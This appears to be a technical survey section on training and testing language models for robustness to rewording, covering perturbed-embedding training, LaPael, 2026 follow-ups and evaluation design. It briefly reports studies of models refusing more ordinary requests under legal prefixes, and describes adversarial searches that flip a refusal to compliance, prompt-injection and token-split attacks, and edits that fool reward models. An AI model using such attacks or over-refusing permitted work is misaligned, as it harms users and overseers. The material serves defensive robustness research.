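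Long contexts need a different kind of test, because the search usually changes only the user's request, which in use may follow a 50-page contract or an hour of conversation. A tester can take pairs of wordings that the model handled identically on their own and place each wording at the beginning, middle and end of documents of several lengths. The documents should be irrelevant to the request, because relevant text could justify a different answer. The tester also needs to run the same wording several times at each length, since the model's behaviour may vary more between runs in a long context.

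A change of context can affect how a model responds to the same request. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more requests when a prefix said that the user was a lawyer or worked for a supreme court. The effect remained when the prefix was reworded, which suggests that the prefix's content was responsible. But the wording could still change the size of the effect. Apertus refused 34 of 200 requests with the original lawyer prefix and 57 with the reworded one, while Llama refused 11 and 12.

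Testing settings and wordings separately would miss failures that occur only when certain settings and wordings are combined. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) examines how a model's behaviour changes when it answers as a particular kind of person. The effects measured with one prompt often predicted behaviour less well after the researchers reworded it. A tester should therefore try several wordings in each important setting, such as with different system prompts, user roles and tools. After a model update, rerunning the wordings that failed before can show whether the developer fixed those faults, but finding new faults requires another search.

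## Training a model on perturbed embeddings to make it more robust

A developer can also train a model on perturbations. After the inner loop finds a perturbation, an outer loop holds it fixed and updates the model's weights so that the model answers well despite it.

### The outer loop

Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, the method that Fu and Barez developed, works through a collection of requests, each with a good reference answer. For each request, the method makes a random choice. With probability p, it runs the inner loop to find a perturbation δ, adds δ to the hidden states of one layer, and changes the weights θ to make the reference answer more likely:

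θ ← θ − α∇J_δ(θ)

J_δ is the loss on the reference answer with the perturbation applied, and α is the step size. Otherwise, the method trains the model on the unperturbed request as usual.

For the two-number classifier, the search moved a harmful request from (1.0, 0.5), where the classifier refuses, to (0.64, 0.02), where the score is −0.1 and it complies. The outer loop might correct this by raising the classifier's constant from −0.5 to −0.3, so that the perturbed request scores 0.1. But this also raises the score of a harmless request at (0.4, 0.2) from −0.1 to 0.1, so the classifier now refuses it too. Ordinary training on harmless requests matters because it penalises such refusals.

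### Cost and coverage compared with written paraphrases

Instead of perturbing embeddings, a developer can have a language model reword the training requests, then train on both versions of each request with the same answer. Writing the paraphrases takes time and computation, but the developer can reuse them in later training runs and discard any that change the meaning.

Perturbations need no outside paraphraser, but each one needs its own search. With eight inner steps, a perturbed example takes eight forward and backward passes to find δ and another to update the weights, up to nine times the computation of an ordinary example. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes training on perturbed embeddings as orders of magnitude more efficient than searching for adversarial text during training, but that search takes far more computation than asking for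 a paraphrase.

Training on paraphrases covers only the wordings that the paraphraser tends to produce. A perturbation can move an embedding in any direction, so training on perturbations may prepare the model for wordings that no paraphraser would produce. It may also prepare the model for hidden states that no sentence produces, and nobody can read a perturbation to check that the reference answer is still right.

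### Results of Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

Fu and Barez fine-tuned three open models and tested them on RobustAlpaca. The scores are win-rates against GPT-4's responses, as in Cao and colleagues' tests, but with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator. They compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning and three other kinds of training:

- Data augmentation adds written paraphrases of 10,000 training requests.
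- Prompt-consistency training uses the same paraphrases, but teaches the model to respond to each one as it does to the original.
- Latent adversarial training, the method of Casper and colleagues, uses perturbations of limited length that make the right answer less likely.

The table gives the worst-case and average win-rates as percentages.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, worst | Llama-3-8B, average | Mistral-7B, worst | Mistral-7B, average | Llama-2-13B, worst | Llama-2-13B, average |
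|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 | 15.39 | 0.01 | 12.62 | 0.04 | 13.24 |
| Data augmentation | 1.77 | 13.75 | 1.64 | 12.38 | 2.50 | 13.34 |
| Prompt consistency | 3.09 | 11.64 | 1.00 | 10.50 | 1.36 | 12.99 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.04 | 14.98 | 1.38 | 12.06 | 2.50 | 13.81 |
| Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing | 1.99 | 15.48 | 1.59 | 14.05 | 4.01 | 14.08 |

Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing had a higher worst-case win-rate than ordinary fine-tuning on all three models, and the highest average of the five kinds of training. But it had the highest worst-case win-rate of the five only on Llama-2-13B. Prompt-consistency training did better on Llama-3-8B, although its average was nearly four points lower, and data augmentation did very slightly better on Mistral-7B.

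Llama-3-8B's win-rate on the original wordings fell from 15.06% to 12.56%, while the other two models' win-rates rose. General ability hardly changed. Average accuracy across six standard tests went from 59.9% to 60.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 58.7% to 58.4% for Mistral-7B.

Fu and Barez then gave Llama-3-8B preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. The average win-rate was 31.53% when the model had first been trained with their method and 24.61% when it had first been fine-tuned in the ordinary way. With their method, the worst-case win-rate was only slightly higher (5.12% against 4.83%) but the best-case rate was much higher (71.20% against 60.95%), so the gap between the best and worst wordings was about ten points wider. The model gave better responses on average, but these results don't show that it had become less sensitive to wording.

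### How much 100 requests can support

The worst-case gains are equivalent to fewer than two requests per model. On a test of 100 requests, the score rises by one percentage point if the worst response to one request changes from a certain loss to a certain win. The gain was 0.55 points on Llama-3-8B and 1.58 on Mistral-7B. The test of Llama-2-13B used only 40 requests, so each counts for 2.5 points, and the gain of 3.97 points is also equivalent to about 1.6 requests.

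The paper also reports two different worst-case win-rates for Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing on the same model (Llama-3-8B) and benchmark, 1.99% in the main comparison and 4.98% in a comparison of variants. Fu and Barez don't explain the difference, which is more than five times the method's gain over ordinary fine-tuning. They sampled responses at temperature 1.0, so chance may account for some of the difference.

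Random variation between responses also lowers worst-case scores, even if wording has no effect. If every response had an independent 15% chance of beating GPT-4's, the chance of winning on all eleven wordings would be less than one in a billion. Averaging the scores of several responses to each wording before picking the worst would reduce this problem.

The averages are steadier, but they are still based on only 100 requests. If the gain after preference training varied between requests with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval around the 6.9-point average would run from about 2 to 12, which would be reasonable evidence of better responses. The gain of 0.09 points on Llama-3-8B before preference training is far too small to be evidence of an improvement.

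In the variant without any ordinary training, the win-rate on original wordings fell from 10.21% to 5.04%, and the average fell from 17.94% to 11.42%. Training only on perturbed hidden states apparently makes a model worse at handling real text.

Another variant, with p set to 0, raises doubts about what the perturbations contribute. It scored 4.67% in the worst case, almost as high as the full method's 4.98%. According to the paper, this variant uses every example for both adversarial and ordinary training, but in the published algorithm, setting p to 0 turns adversarial training off. If the researchers ran the algorithm as published, this variant was ordinary fine-tuning, and the perturbations added almost nothing. A comparison with random perturbations of the same length would also help, but the paper doesn't include one.

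### LaPael: learned noise for new facts

An earlier method did include that kind of comparison. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Paraphrasing*, wanted models to learn new facts from documents without tying those facts to the documents' wording. Their method, LaPael, imitates ordinary paraphrases instead of searching for harmful ones:

1. GPT-3.5-turbo writes ten paraphrases of each sentence in a training set, keeping the key answer unchanged.
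2. Small networks in five early layers of the model learn to add noise to the original sentence. They learn to make its hidden states vary in the same way as those of the ten paraphrases, with a similar average and spread.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on new documents with this noise switched on, then removes the small networks.

The noise multiplies each number h in a hidden state:

h → h × (1 − m + m × z)

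Here z is random noise whose distribution depends on the input, and m is a mask between 0 and 1 for each token. If z is 1.2, a number in the embedding grows by 10% when m is 0.5 and stays the same when m is 0. Training pushes m towards 0 for names, because noise there could change the fact.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an open model, on short statements of fact and then asked it questions about them. The table gives F1 scores for three sets of questions. F1 here measures how many words the model's answers share with the correct ones.

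| Training | SQuAD | StreamingQA | ArchivalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.1 | 88.3 | 76.2 |
| With random noise | 77.9 | 87.8 | 75.8 |
| With ten written paraphrases | 80.5 | 92.3 | 81.2 |
| LaPael | 84.5 | 91.3 | 84.8 |

LaPael did better than written paraphrases on two of the three sets. Its advantage over random noise was smaller on real articles about recent events (46.5 against 43.8) and close to zero on articles about recent films (32.6 against 32.4).

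The small networks can be reused, since those trained on SQuAD sentences also helped the model learn medical facts, raising its F1 score from 62.0 to 68.0. Kang and colleagues estimate that the networks add only about 1% to the computation of a fine-tuning step. However, their experiments averaged over four samples of noise, and the estimate doesn't appear to include the extra passes this requires.

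Training on the new facts made the model less accurate on old ones. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 59.0% of questions about where famous people were born. This fell to 52.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 39.9% after LaPael and 33.5% after training with written paraphrases.

LaPael's tests show that a model can use a fact outside the training sentence that contained it, but they don't measure whether the model's answers stay the same when someone rewords a question.

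### Follow-up work in 2026

The closest successor to Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses written rewordings to test models that answer questions about pictures. It found that reinforcement learning with a single instruction template can make these models sensitive to wording. When the template changed, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 1.2 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark, while the trained version lost 4.4.

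Their remedy combines five written templates, a reward that separates wrong answers from badly formatted ones, and perturbations of the instruction's embeddings. As in Fu and Barez's outer loop, the perturbation stays fixed while the weights change. A penalty also discourages the model from responding differently with and without the perturbation.

Tang and colleagues tested combinations of these parts on exam questions, using three training runs for each. They treat differences under about 1.5 points as inconclusive.

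| Training | Change in accuracy with new templates (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One template, ordinary reward | −2.3 |
| One template, new reward and perturbations | −0.9 |
| Five templates and new reward | 0.0 |
| Five templates, new reward and perturbations | +0.6 |

Adding perturbations to the five templates and the new reward made a difference of 0.6 points, well within the noise, so Tang and colleagues don't claim that the perturbations are necessary.

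*SecPO* (2026) reported less favourable results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. It tried six ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against attacks made of adjustable embeddings. Afterwards, written attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of written attacks. The researchers used text for the rest of their experiments.

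In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf and Kudriashov (2026) split a prompt into different tokens from those the tokenizer would choose, which can't change its meaning because the characters stay the same. They train the model to respond consistently to both versions. This made three families of models more robust to attacks that use unusual token splits, but somewhat lowered their accuracy on benchmarks. Whether it also protected them against other attacks depended on the training objective.

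### Testing the model after training

Testing a model with the same search used in training would mostly show whether it had learned to resist that search. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) measured how well protection against one kind of attack carries over to others. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against reward models after several kinds of training. In the first three attacks, the attacker edits a rejected response until it scores higher than the preferred one. The last attack succeeds if inserting an unrelated sentence into the preferred response raises its score.

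| Training | Random edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Written paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
| Random edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
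| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |

Each attack was least successful against the model trained on it, except for the language model's swaps, which no model was trained on. Training on perturbed embeddings helped only a little against any of the attacks. The success rates are high partly because the attacks could take up to 512 steps. None of the attacks paraphrases the text, so the table doesn't show which training method works best against rewording.

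Tang and colleagues provide a mathematical reason for testing on real text. They prove that a model's average reward on the training wordings and on the test wordings can differ by at most

Δ × η

where Δ is the range of possible rewards and η is the total variation distance between the two distributions of wordings. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no wording in common. With rewards from 0 to 1 and an η of 0.2, the averages can differ by at most 0.2. But if every perturbed embedding in training matches no sentence, training and test have nothing in common. Then η is 1, and the formula guarantees nothing about real wordings.

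As Tang and colleagues point out, a model that always gives the same wrong answer satisfies their consistency condition perfectly, so the test after training should also include requests whose meaning has changed.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of models that control robots, has most of the features such a test needs. The researchers trained one model on paraphrased instructions and a control model on only the original instructions, using the same number of steps so that extra training alone couldn't explain an improvement. They tested both on paraphrases that neither had seen. They also gave the robot wrong instructions to check that it hadn't learned to ignore language, and it succeeded in fewer than 3% of those trials. The model remained weakest on typos and unusual capitalisation, which the training had not included. Adding a penalty for inconsistent responses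 made no measurable difference.

To test a language model, a developer can set aside some requests before training and have people and a different language model reword them afterwards. A new search that works directly on text, without gradients, is also useful, because training can make the gradients misleading while the model still fails on some wordings. If the model trained on wordings it had failed on before, the developer should report the results for those separately, since success on them may only show that the model has memorised the answers.
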